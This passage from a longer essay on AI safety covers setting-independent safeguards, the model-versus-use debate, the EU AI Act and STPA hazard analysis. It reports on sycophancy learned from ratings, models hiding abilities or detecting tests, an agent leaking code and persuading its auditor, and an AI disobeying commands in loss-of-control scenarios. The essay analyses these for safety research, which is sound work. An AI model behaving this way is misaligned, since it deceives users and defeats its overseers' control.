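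## Which safety work can be done without knowing the setting

An outside auditor who examines an AI model before its release has to judge it without seeing how a hospital, school or bank uses it. The examination is still useful because safety depends only partly on the setting. Developers also do much of their safety work before release, and some of it protects people they will never meet.

### Parts that interact weakly

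Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, explained in 1962 why people can often study one part of a complex system without studying the rest. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions are strong within each part but weak between parts. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room.

Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in one room halves every five minutes, and a difference between two rooms halves every five hours. After an hour, an 8-degree gap between cubicles has shrunk to 0.002 degrees, but an 8-degree gap between rooms is still about 7 degrees. We can therefore predict how a room evens out over the next hour without considering the other rooms. To predict tomorrow's temperatures, we also need the other rooms' average temperatures, but not the temperature of each cubicle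 in them.

The instructions in a software library that decodes image files depend heavily on one another, but the outside world affects the library mainly through the file it receives. So engineers can test whether a damaged file crashes the library without knowing whether the picture shows a beach or a tumour.

A chatbot that advises a patient is much harder to study apart from its user, because each reply affects what the patient types next. Users can also affect a model over time through training. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the model seems to have learned to flatter users because they liked praise. Whether a model and its users interact weakly enough to study separately is therefore a question of fact, and the answer can differ from one danger to another.

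Simon also argued for specialisation, using the example of two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 pieces. Each time they add a piece, there is a 1 percent chance that a telephone call interrupts them and the unfinished work falls apart. The first builds each watch in a single run and succeeds in about four attempts in 100,000. The second builds stable units of ten pieces and completes nine out of ten units. A security team that had to study every hospital before repairing a memory error would, like the first watchmaker, rarely finish.

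### Models whose uses nobody can list

The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee how customers will use it, but can still make changes that reach all of them.

Suppose thousands of companies build products on one model, and attackers try to use these products to get instructions for a weapon. Nine in ten companies install a filter that stops 99 percent of the attempts, and the rest install nothing. If attackers try all the products equally, 10.9 percent of attempts succeed, nearly all of them against the companies without a filter. If the developer instead trains the model to refuse 95 percent of the attempts, 5 percent succeed against every product. With both measures, about 0.5 percent succeed if the measures fail independently. The filter stops more attempts than the training does where it is installed, but the developer can't count on every company installing it.

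Some safety work can be done without knowing the setting because the danger it addresses is much the same in every product. Few settings justify helping a stranger with a biological weapon. Deception by the model is another such danger, since a hospital and a bank both have a problem if a model hides its abilities from the people who test it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

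### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The clearest recent example of safety work done without knowing the setting comes from ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs rely on. Such proofs used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

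The work started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. For each of 239 fuzz tests, a proof shows that the compiled program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, including those the test never tried. The program doesn't crash, make a memory error or fail any of the checks that programmers had written into it. Testing every such input would be impossible, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

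Many attacks on computers start from a memory error, so this guarantee is valuable to almost anyone who uses the libraries, and nobody had to know who those users were to provide it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies within a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip, a particular processor design, running Linux. A laptop with another kind of processor runs different compiled code, which the proof does not directly cover. The proof also does not cover medical scans larger than 64 megabytes, or ensure that software using the library displays the right patient's scan.

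These conditions, like the distances in Jackson's lift, are easy to check. A technician can look up the processor and file size in a minute.

In one project, Claude formalised some of Anthropic's code and found real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude from it that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that offers this kind of service, so they have an interest in saying this, but the point follows from Jackson's formula. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean many different things.

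### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of a closed model, which customers reach over the internet, can watch for abuse, add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run a copy on their own machines. Users can delete a filter outside the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. The only safety measures that remain are those built into the model itself, and the developer has to build them in before knowing who will download it.

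The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes growing fears at the time that more autonomous AI would make hacking much easier. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent.

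The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model still kept about five sixths of the improvement over the previous model, K3, which had solved only 33.3 percent. One likely reason is that breaking into software takes much the same understanding as writing and repairing it. Moonshot wanted a model that was good at programming, and removing the material on attacks does not remove that understanding.

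The safety benefit of the cut also depends on what else attackers can get. By Moonshot's count, an open model from its rival DeepSeek solved 85.7 percent of the same tasks. An attacker who can download either model will prefer DeepSeek's for this purpose. K3.1 Pro therefore adds less danger than its score suggests, and the fall from 90.5 overstates how much harm the cut prevents. The cut also makes the model less useful to defenders, since companies use the same skills to look for security holes in their own systems.

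Still, data filtering seems to be the best safeguard available for open models. The Singapore Consensus calls it the hardest safeguard to remove after release, and estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It doesn't treat filtering as sufficient, because someone with the right data can retrain a model for harm, and it recommends that developers try such retraining themselves before publishing the weights. Its 2026 edition also made *societal resilience*, meaning preparation for failures and misuse that nobody prevented, one of four main research areas because prevention efforts had fallen short.

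### The email and the attachment

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against looking for safety inside a model. It appeared in AI as Normal Technology, their newsletter about the limits of AI, and begins with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself can be ordinary. It might tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask her to read the attached document. The harmful part is in the document, which the model that wrote the email has never seen. A model that refused to write every email of this sort would also refuse to write many honest ones.

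They argue that defences against misuse should therefore mostly be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail. Since someone can always misuse the model, tests by hired attackers should give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do, rather than try to establish whether misuse is possible. Outsiders should lead these tests, because developers have little reason to look hard for abilities they can't remove.

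The essay's title is broader than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are mainly concerned with misuse, and that their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and hostile inputs. They exclude over-reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they think studying models makes sense. They also allow exceptions within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

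A correction they added to the essay is more revealing than the exceptions. They had first listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another case where the model alone could decide. A reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but they still thought it reasonable for a developer to refuse all nude images, because the cost of doing so is bearable, unlike the cost of refusing all emails. The reasoning has a simple form. If a share p of some type of request is malicious, each malicious request does harm H when the model complies, and each honest one brings benefit B, then refusing them all is worthwhile when

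p × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose an honest email does 1 unit of good and a phishing email does 1,000 units of harm. If one request in 10,000 comes from a criminal, writing the email does 0.1 units of expected harm and almost 1 unit of expected good, so the model should write it. If one request in 100 comes from a criminal, the expected harm rises to 10 units, and the model should refuse.

A developer can estimate these quantities without knowing any particular customer. But it then applies one average to all customers, even though p varies a great deal between them. A security firm that companies hire to attack their own systems asks for attack code all day, with permission. An app that advertises fake nude pictures of classmates gets hardly any honest requests. Unless the developer can tell these customers apart, the same refusal rule will be too strict for the security firm and too lax for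 the app.

Changes in AI since 2024 have weakened part of the essay. Its examples assume a chatbot that writes one text and sees none of the surrounding context. An agent that finds the victims, writes the email and builds the attachment can see the harmful part of the job, so it has better grounds for refusing, although a careful criminal can divide the job among several agents. The essay also plays down help with biological weapons on the grounds that the information is already online and the laboratory work is the hard part. The Singapore Consensus now reports that models outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of dangerous biology and chemistry. Doing well on these tests is not the same as succeeding in a laboratory, but the results make the point about freely available information less reassuring.

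### "Safe general-purpose AI" as a contradiction

Dobbe (2025) goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the first International AI Safety Report. That report, a review by 96 experts, defined the safety of an AI system mainly in terms of harmful outputs and described the system without its users. Dobbe argues that this confuses safety with reliability, the mistake Leveson had warned against. For example, a face recognition system can be dangerous because it is accurate, if an authority uses it to persecute a minority.

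From this Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Engineers can define safety only for a whole system in use, and then work out what each part has to do. With a model meant for every purpose, they have no such system to start from. He adds that these models suffer from what Leveson calls the *curse of flexibility*. Steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such physical limits, so people add functions until nobody understands the result. For many dangerous uses, Dobbe would prefer simpler models that engineers can analyse.

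The first part of the argument is sound. A developer who calls a general-purpose model safe without naming a use makes a claim that no one can check. The developer's work may still be useful, and Dobbe accepts that it may make a model more reliable.

His preference for simpler models is a separate claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Epic built its first sepsis model for one purpose, and the model still missed two thirds of the cases at Michigan. Penda used a general-purpose model, and its clinicians made fewer errors, at least in their notes. Both outcomes depended a good deal on how people had fitted the model into their work. Someone still has to test a model with a narrow purpose, but the purpose helps engineers know what to test.

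### Safe AI or safe use

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) make a similar distinction in *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI*. They point out that an AI model can help control a dangerous process without the model itself having to be safe. A chemical plant could let a model adjust a reactor if a simple mechanical valve opened whenever the pressure got too high.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, apply this to systems with different amounts of AI. A self-driving car has enough conventional engineering around its model to check the model independently. An agent at the other extreme consists of a general language model and a few instructions, so people tend to put the safeguards into the model. Bloomfield and Rushby think this gives little assurance. Training removes many bad outputs but leaves a huge number of rare ones, so such a system also needs checks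 from outside.

A valve responds to pressure, but no comparable instrument can check whether a legal letter is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that checking the output of such a system will often take more AI, and they want the checker to be different in kind from the model it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. Making that checker reliable is itself work on a model. Their closing slogan, that people should stop trying to align models and start using AI safely, is therefore stronger than their argument. Elsewhere in the paper they call improvements inside the model "welcome and necessary".

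They also doubted, in October 2025, that AI would become powerful enough to threaten human control any time soon. This doubt matters to the dispute because an outside check works better against a model that makes mistakes than against one that tries to evade it. Nine months later, the Singapore Consensus called for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. If such behaviour spreads, engineers will need both better checks and models less inclined to evade them.

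### When better technology increases the danger

Some researchers who try to make advanced AI follow human intentions argue that whether a technical advance is good can depend on who gets it. An obedient model will help someone build an unsafe one if asked. Tools that reveal how a model works also help companies build the next model faster, and so may intensify a race between them. A truthful model gives true answers even to people who plan to do harm. These researchers still want the work to continue, but they want anyone who does it to think about which companies and governments will use the results, and for what.

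A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, describes a way in which this could happen without any bad intentions. Hardly anyone deploys a model that fails all the time. As it improves, it becomes useful long before it becomes trustworthy, and its owner earns the profits while everybody shares the risk. The speaker calls this stretch the "ditch of danger". Suppose a model fails seriously in 10 percent of tasks, and people therefore give it only 1,000 tasks a day. Researchers cut the failures to 1 percent, and people start giving it a million. Serious failures rise from 100 a day to 10,000. (So do the successes, from 900 to 990,000, and whether the exchange is worth it depends on how bad a failure is.)

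Safety work may be worth doing if it helps on average, even if it sometimes does harm. Seat belts also protect bank robbers, but engineers don't need to know who will drive the car. This reasoning holds up well for a great deal of safety work. Repairing a memory error in an image library helps millions of people and is very unlikely to set off a race. But whether work helps on average depends on facts about the world, and the claim is harder to defend for methods that mainly make powerful systems more useful. The result of the calculation above depends on whether use grows more than tenfold, which no test of the model can measure.

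### What survives of separation

Most people in this dispute accept more of their opponents' case than the titles of their work suggest. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place of use, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. At the 2023 Stanford workshop, the philosopher Seth Lazar called for combining deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power (Stanford HAI, 2024). These positions are reasonable but give developers little practical guidance. It helps to ask which kind of separation an argument is about.

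On Simon's account, different people can do the technical and the social work when the two parts meet at a narrow, well-described boundary, such as a file of limited size. Dobbe warns that engineers tend to study the technical parts and social scientists the social ones, so neither group studies how the parts interact. This is a serious problem for a sepsis alert, because whether patients get treated depends on how a busy doctor responds to the score.

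Division of labour also fails when specialists wrongly think they have accounted for everyone who will use their product. The Edinburgh Futures Institute gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Their accuracy depends on the patient's skin colour, which is part of the setting, even though they seem to rely on physics alone. The engineers treated skin colour as a constant and did not ensure that the devices were accurate for people with darker skin. During the Covid pandemic, the devices routinely failed to detect dangerously low oxygen in these patients.

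The critics have shown that safety work done before anyone knows how a system will be used can't support the conclusion that a later use will be safe, though none of them has shown that such work is useless.

The claim that a result holds everywhere needs the most care, because it is often true of the machine and false of the harm:

| Safety work | What holds in any setting | What depends on the setting |
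|---|---|---|
| Proof that a library cannot crash | No crash on inputs below the size limit, if the processor and operating system behave as modelled | Whether users have that processor, and whether a crash was the main danger |
| Removing cyberattack material from training | The model starts with less skill at attacks | Which other models attackers can download, and whether they can retrain this one |
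| Refusing to make sexual images of children | The image is harmful whoever asks for it | Little, apart from how hard users try to get round the refusal |
| Refusing to write phishing emails | Very little, because the text may be harmless | What the sender attaches, and who receives it |
| Making a prediction less sensitive to noise | The output changes less when the input does | Whether the model predicts the right thing |

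The critics' arguments are strong against the claim that a model is safe everywhere, but much weaker against the claim that a measure makes harm less likely in nearly every place where people will use the model. A careful developer would make the second claim about most of the measures in the table above.

### How far to stretch the word

Part of the disagreement is about what "safety" means. If it includes every harm that involves AI, nobody can assess it from a model alone. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026) calls safety in AI an "emergent and disputed concept" and notes that people disagree on whether the term refers to present harms to society or to future threats to human existence.

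*The difference between AI safety and responsible AI* argues for a narrower use of the term "AI safety". It lists fake pornography, misinformation, unsafe diagnoses and addictive apps as harms that people should stamp out, but says this work should have another name, because "AI safety" suggests that the technology needs fixing rather than the application. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that the harm lies in the use, but they conclude that safety work should move outside the model.

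Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for defining AI safety broadly. They object to the habit of equating it with preventing human extinction because they think this discourages researchers with other motives and makes people who doubt the extinction arguments resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the field deals with many practical problems of existing systems. The largest group of papers was about noise and unusual data.

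The review is good evidence against the narrow meaning, though its breadth comes partly from its method. The search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so work on classifying noisy images could count if safety was a stated motive. The search also ended in November 2023, before much of the present work on agents. The reviewers left out papers that contributed only to one field of application and offered no wider lesson. That was sensible for a survey of general methods, but it would have excluded much of the work that depends most on the setting, so the review can't show how much safety work depends on it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh name the meaning of "sociotechnical AI safety" as a question for later research.

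If "safety" has a broad meaning, a reader who learns that a fifth of a company's researchers work on it can't tell whether they are preventing weapons, insults or copyright claims. A narrow meaning can leave the Kenyan clinics and the welfare applicants in Amsterdam to a department with less influence. People can avoid much of this trouble by specifying which harm they mean and who might suffer it when they claim that something is safe. For example, a developer can test the claim "The model rarely helps a novice make a nerve agent" but not the claim "The model is safe".

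### How European law divides the work

Legislators have to assign these duties while researchers still argue about them. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, separates the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it at work. Its most detailed rules are for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, score borrowers or help decide who gets welfare.

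Article 15 makes the provider responsible for accuracy, robustness and security. It is broader than the usual robustness test because it includes errors that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data. The system must meet a standard appropriate to its *intended purpose*, which the provider defines. Other articles require the provider to tell the deployer how accurate the system is and what could reduce that accuracy. The provider therefore has to write down a good part of what Jackson calls its domain assumptions.

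Under Article 26, the deployer is responsible for keeping those assumptions true. It must follow the instructions, appoint people with the training and authority to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system and tell the provider about serious problems. Under Article 27, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers must also assess, before first use, which groups the system will affect, how it could harm them, and what to do if it does.

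The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that developers need were late. Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of the largest models to test for and reduce society-wide risks.

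The Act's division of duties between provider and deployer matches the division between machine and setting fairly well, and an organisation that plays both parts, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, has both sets of duties. But neither set covers some harms, such as bad chatbot advice to the person with the sudden headache. Someone who uses a chatbot at home is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal use. A general chatbot that its developer does not offer for medical purposes is normally not a high-risk system, and bad advice to one patient is not a risk to society as a whole. Other laws, such as those on product liability, may help the patient afterwards.

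A private employer that uses software to screen job applicants must follow the provider's instructions and oversee the software, but Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require it to assess the effect on applicants beforehand. The provider may never learn how the employer's managers use the scores.

The largest gap is that the Act doesn't plainly oblige anyone to test a system with the staff who will use it, in their own workplace, before it is deployed. The provider of a sepsis model can show that its alerts are as accurate as the instructions state, and a hospital can train its nurses as Article 26 requires. Whether those nurses will still respond to the alerts in the sixth month, when most have turned out to be false, depends on both the model's accuracy and the training. The Act does oblige the hospital to monitor the system once it is running.

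Dobbe expected such problems. He argues that the Act rests on product safety standards, which concentrate on technical measures, and that deployers and authorities will need further measures of their own. He also criticises the European Union for assigning technical and non-technical measures to different working groups when it drafted its code of practice for general-purpose models. Each group could do its part well and still leave it to the other to consider how the nurse and the alert work together.

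## Hazard analysis that includes people and institutions

Safety engineers have a method for studying a nurse and an alert together, based on a theory of how accidents happen. Leveson (2004) argues that such theories can filter the causes investigators consider, and that most describe an accident as a chain of events. In an example from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers can break this chain with better metal or a barrier around the tank.

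Describing an accident as a chain of failures works poorly when nothing broke. The handbook gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

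Leveson's alternative, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (*STAMP*), treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that acts on something else to keep it within safe limits. It receives feedback about the results and forms beliefs, called its *process model*, about the state of whatever it controls. Accidents often happen because those beliefs are false. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The sensors reported a touchdown, so the computer treated the craft as landed and switched off the thrusters in mid-air. At Warsaw, the control logic made the opposite error and treated an aircraft on the runway as flying.

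Managers and regulators are controllers too. A manager controls staff through instructions and budgets and gets reports back, while a regulator controls a company through rules and inspections. Dobbe lists four things that every controller needs: a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an adequate model of what it controls. He argues that the Dutch childcare benefits system fell short on all four. Officials acted on illegitimate data, had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family, and had set no limits that would have protected families.

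### The method applied to a benefits chatbot

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (*STPA*) is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP. An invented case illustrates its four steps. A city offers its residents a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit. A vendor runs the chatbot, caseworkers decide on claims, and a benefits manager is responsible for both. If a case is too complicated, the chatbot tells the resident to book an appointment with a caseworker.

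In the first step, analysts name the losses, which are outcomes the affected people want to avoid, and then the hazards that could lead to them.

- Loss 1: a resident who is entitled to money goes without it.
- Loss 2: a resident receives too much and later has to repay it.
- Loss 3: outsiders learn private facts about a resident.
- Hazard A: an entitled resident has asked the city for help but has not filed a claim (loss 1).
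- Hazard B: a claim contains wrong information (losses 1 and 2).
- Hazard C: the chatbot stores private details that it does not need (loss 3).

Each hazard can be restated as a constraint on the whole system. Hazard A becomes the constraint that an entitled resident who asks for help must be able to file a claim without delay.

The second step is to draw the control structure, usually as boxes with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. A table can hold the same information.

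| Controller | Control actions | Acts on | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| City council | Sets the benefit rules | Benefits manager | Yearly spending, number of claims |
| Benefits manager | Sends rule changes; suspends the chatbot's advice on a topic | Vendor and chatbot | Test scores, number of conversations |
| Benefits manager | Sets the number of appointments | Caseworkers | Time from claim to decision |
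| Vendor | Updates the model and its documents | Chatbot | Conversation logs |
| Chatbot | Advises; refers to a caseworker | Resident | Whatever the resident types |
| Caseworker | Approves or rejects a claim | Claim | The form, the interview |

The right-hand column already contains a warning. Nobody in the city learns what residents do after they close the chat window.

In the third step, analysts check each control action for four kinds of *unsafe control actions*, or ways it could lead to a hazard. The controller may not give the action when someone needs it, may give it when it does harm, may give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or may stop it too soon or continue it too long. The next table shows the results for two of the eight control actions.

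| | Chatbot refers a resident to a caseworker | Manager suspends advice while the rules change |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The chatbot answers a case that it cannot judge | The chatbot goes on explaining the old rules |
| Given when harmful | The resident waits for an appointment when she should file today | Residents lose the chatbot's help on the last day for claims |
| Wrong time or order | The referral comes after so many questions that the resident has given up | The suspension starts a week after the new rules do |
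| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because a referral is a single event | Advice resumes before the vendor has loaded the new rules |

The fourth step is to trace how each unsafe action could come about. Suppose a woman with irregular earnings asks the chatbot whether she can get housing benefit. The chatbot can't determine this and refers her to a caseworker. The next free appointment is in three weeks. At the appointment, the caseworker helps her file a correct claim, which the city approves. But the city pays the benefit only from the day a resident files the form, so at €30 a day, the 21-day wait costs her €630 in rent money.

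Analysts look for the causes in the controllers' beliefs, the feedback they receive and how others carry out the controllers' actions. The vendor believed that a referral was always the cautious choice, much as the designers of the Thai eye screening believed it was for unreadable photographs. Its tests count a referral in a difficult case as correct. The caseworker sees the date of the claim but not the date of the chat, and the manager's figures measure the wait from the claim, so the three lost weeks don't appear in anybody's records.

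The harm comes from the city's rule about start dates combined with the caseworkers' waiting list, so no test of the model would reveal this hazard, however many conversations it included. The case was too complicated for the chatbot, and an evaluator who knew benefits law would mark the reply as correct.

The resulting design requirement is that the city must count a claim from the day of the referral, provided that the resident agrees to have the date recorded and files within, say, six weeks. Most of this requirement falls outside the software, and the council has to approve it. Until it does, the chatbot must tell residents to file the form before they book an appointment, and the manager's monthly report must show the number of days between referral and claim. The interim measure needs its own analysis, because people who fill in a form without help make more mistakes, which is hazard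 B. STPA is meant to be repeated several times in this way.

### Trials on systems that people were building or using

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three kinds of AI. The first was a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies in the Netherlands. Rismani met the developer and a data scientist, and otherwise relied on a published paper. The second was a Canadian project to let a learning program set insulin doses for people with diabetes. She met two researchers in that field every month for eight months. The third was image generators that artists use to plan videos. She interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. Rismani did the analyses herself, her co-authors reviewed them, and she compared the hazards with the literature and experts' opinions.

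The four steps worked for all three systems, but two of the steps needed changes. The usual losses, such as death and damage to property, were too narrow, so Rismani and colleagues added losses of performance and social losses, such as the loss of privacy, a patient's comfort or an artist's creativity. They also found that the same component can change its place in the control structure. For example, a sepsis alert informs a doctor who is free to ignore it. If the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the alert controls the doctor, and the hazards are different even though the model is the same.

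They also found causes that an audit of one component would miss. Teams that build image models often use data that another group collected earlier, and have no way to report problems to that group. An analyst responsible for setting safety requirements may have no time to review the data before a launch. A retrained model can also gain abilities that the existing safeguards weren't designed to handle. Analysts using STPA had rarely had to consider this kind of cause in machines with fixed functions. They used this work to write a guideline called PHASE, which they tried out with graduate students.

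The closest real counterpart to the benefits chatbot is Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. It applies written rules and does not learn from data. The city describes it in a public register of algorithms. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how much outsiders could learn from that register about the system surrounding the tool. The study's eight participants were four city employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two from civil society organisations.

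Six of the eight took part in three-hour mapping workshops, with the city's staff and the outsiders in separate groups. Each participant got a large printed map of the system, drawn mainly from the register, and 11 questions to help them find what was missing. They worked alone for 40 minutes, then discussed their maps and kept drawing. The researchers merged the six maps and did the rest of the STPA themselves.

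People added different things depending on their jobs. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve such tools. The civil society staff added ways to complain and asked who had taken part in the risk assessments, and whether those assessments still applied to the current version of the software. De Troya and colleagues used the combined map to trace how an eligible person could lose benefits. A government record is out of date, so Avola gives the wrong result. The caseworker trusts the result because Avola seems only to apply the law. The resident complains, and the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody compares complaints, the city never notices that the same error keeps occurring.

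This path is hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that the city had violated anyone's rights. But they found a gap in the feedback. The register stated only that the city had carried out an assessment of fundamental rights. When the researchers obtained the assessment, they found that the city kept no error figures. In response to the question about them, the city had written that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, which it could not know without counting them.

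The ombudsman's staff added least to the maps and doubted their value. One called the approach "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which starts from a person's experience. The other noticed that the line between resident and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. The same criticism applies to the benefits chatbot table above, which has a box for the resident but nothing about what it is like to ask for help with the rent and then wait three weeks. No caseworkers or benefit applicants took part in the study, so it can't show what they would have added.

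### Trials on advanced AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is a desk study, without participants, of a hypothetical AI company. In the scenario, an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness does research and might leak secret code, while other AI models and a human auditor check its work. Mylius took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety argument so that he could compare his results with it. He listed 18 hazards and at least 24 control actions, and analysed four unsafe control actions in detail.

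Two of Mylius's examples concern people. In one, the security team notices an attempted leak but delays shutting the agent down, because the company wants the project finished and the team has no authority to insist. In the other, the agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless. The cause is partly technical, since the agent has a channel to the auditor, and partly human, since auditors can be persuaded. Mylius concludes that STPA revealed causes that a less structured analysis may miss. His comparison with the earlier sketch is weak because the sketch was never meant to be complete and he had read it before he started.

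Some researchers worry that people could lose the ability to direct or stop advanced AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used the control loop to sort the ways this might happen. They examined each part of a simple arrangement, in which a human controls a system that contains an AI, and described 16 scenarios. These include an operator who thinks more slowly than the AI acts, an organisation too dependent on the AI to switch it off, and a government that relaxes its rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. In one scenario, the AI disobeys a command because it correctly judges that obeying would be dangerous, and the operator loses control even though the outcome may be good.

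The result is a table of prompts for analysts who are stuck on the fourth step. Barrett and colleagues tried it on one imaginary case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found it straightforward to apply, but they had written it themselves and did not compare it with any other method. They also left out managers, regulators and groups of interacting AI agents, so their version of the method covers less of the institution than Leveson's theory does.

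### From hazards to a safety case

A list of hazards does not tell a city council whether to switch the chatbot on. For that, engineers can write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Mylius shows how to build one from the results of an STPA. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a certain context. Below it are claims that each loss is prevented, then each hazard, then each unsafe control action, and at the bottom is evidence that the city has dealt with each cause. One branch for the chatbot might read:

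1. The chatbot is acceptably safe for advising adults in this city about housing benefit.
2. One reason is that no entitled resident goes without money because of it.
3. That holds because residents who ask for help can file a claim without delay, or lose nothing by waiting.
4. In particular, a referral to a caseworker does not cost them any benefit.
5. The evidence is the council's decision to count claims from the day of the referral, and records from a month's trial in which the two dates matched for every referred claim.

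Several of these claims depend on facts about the city, which are domain assumptions in Jackson's sense. A useful safety case includes these assumptions and a way for someone to notice if they stop being true.

| Assumption | How the city checks it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Referred residents see a caseworker within six weeks | Weekly waiting times | The city extends the period for filing |
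| The vendor loads new rules before they take effect | The manager asks test questions on the first morning | The manager suspends advice on that benefit |
| Residents know that a referral is not a rejection | A caseworker telephones a sample of people who never booked | The vendor rewrites the message |

The middle row covers tests that fail to detect outdated rules. If the vendor writes its test questions from the same documents the chatbot uses for its answers, a chatbot with last year's rules will get full marks.

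Each branch also shows what to revise when something changes. If the council repealed its decision on start dates, a benchmark score would stay the same, but the fifth line would no longer hold and the four lines above it would lose their support.

A safety case that depends on many claims needs strong support for each one. If it depends on 20 independent claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 82 percent. The hardest claim to support is usually the unwritten one that the list of losses, hazards and causes is complete. Mylius thinks that following the pattern builds confidence that nothing important is missing, but Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no method of hazard analysis can guarantee this. A safety case can also become paperwork, so Mylius wants the analysis to lead directly to action and cites the lessons of the Nimrod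 Review, a British inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft in Afghanistan.

### Effort and imagination

The third step asks four questions about each control action, so the benefits chatbot, with eight control actions, takes 32 questions. Mylius's 24 control actions would take 96. If 60 of those 96 cases were hazardous, and each had two to five causes, a number Rismani and colleagues consider easy to find, the analysts would have 120 to 300 scenarios to address. A small city has nobody to do this work, and an AI company in a hurry may not want to do it.

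Analysts can reduce the work by starting with the worst losses. Rismani and colleagues advise drawing only three or four controllers and controlled processes at first. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found flaws in the company's services. Google estimated that these flaws had contributed to at least four serious incidents, which an earlier analysis would probably have prevented. That is a good result for the effort, but Google made the estimate with hindsight, and the pilot concerned the reliability of services rather than AI.

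He expects language models to take over part of the routine work. They could fill in most of the table of unsafe control actions in seconds. But a model could not account for the fact that this city pays benefits only from the filing date unless somebody gave it the rule, and the analysts might not think to do so.

The deeper difficulty with STPA is that it prompts analysts to consider what could go wrong without listing the possibilities. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed format for writing scenarios, both to help beginners who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several different analysts work on the same system and compare their lists.

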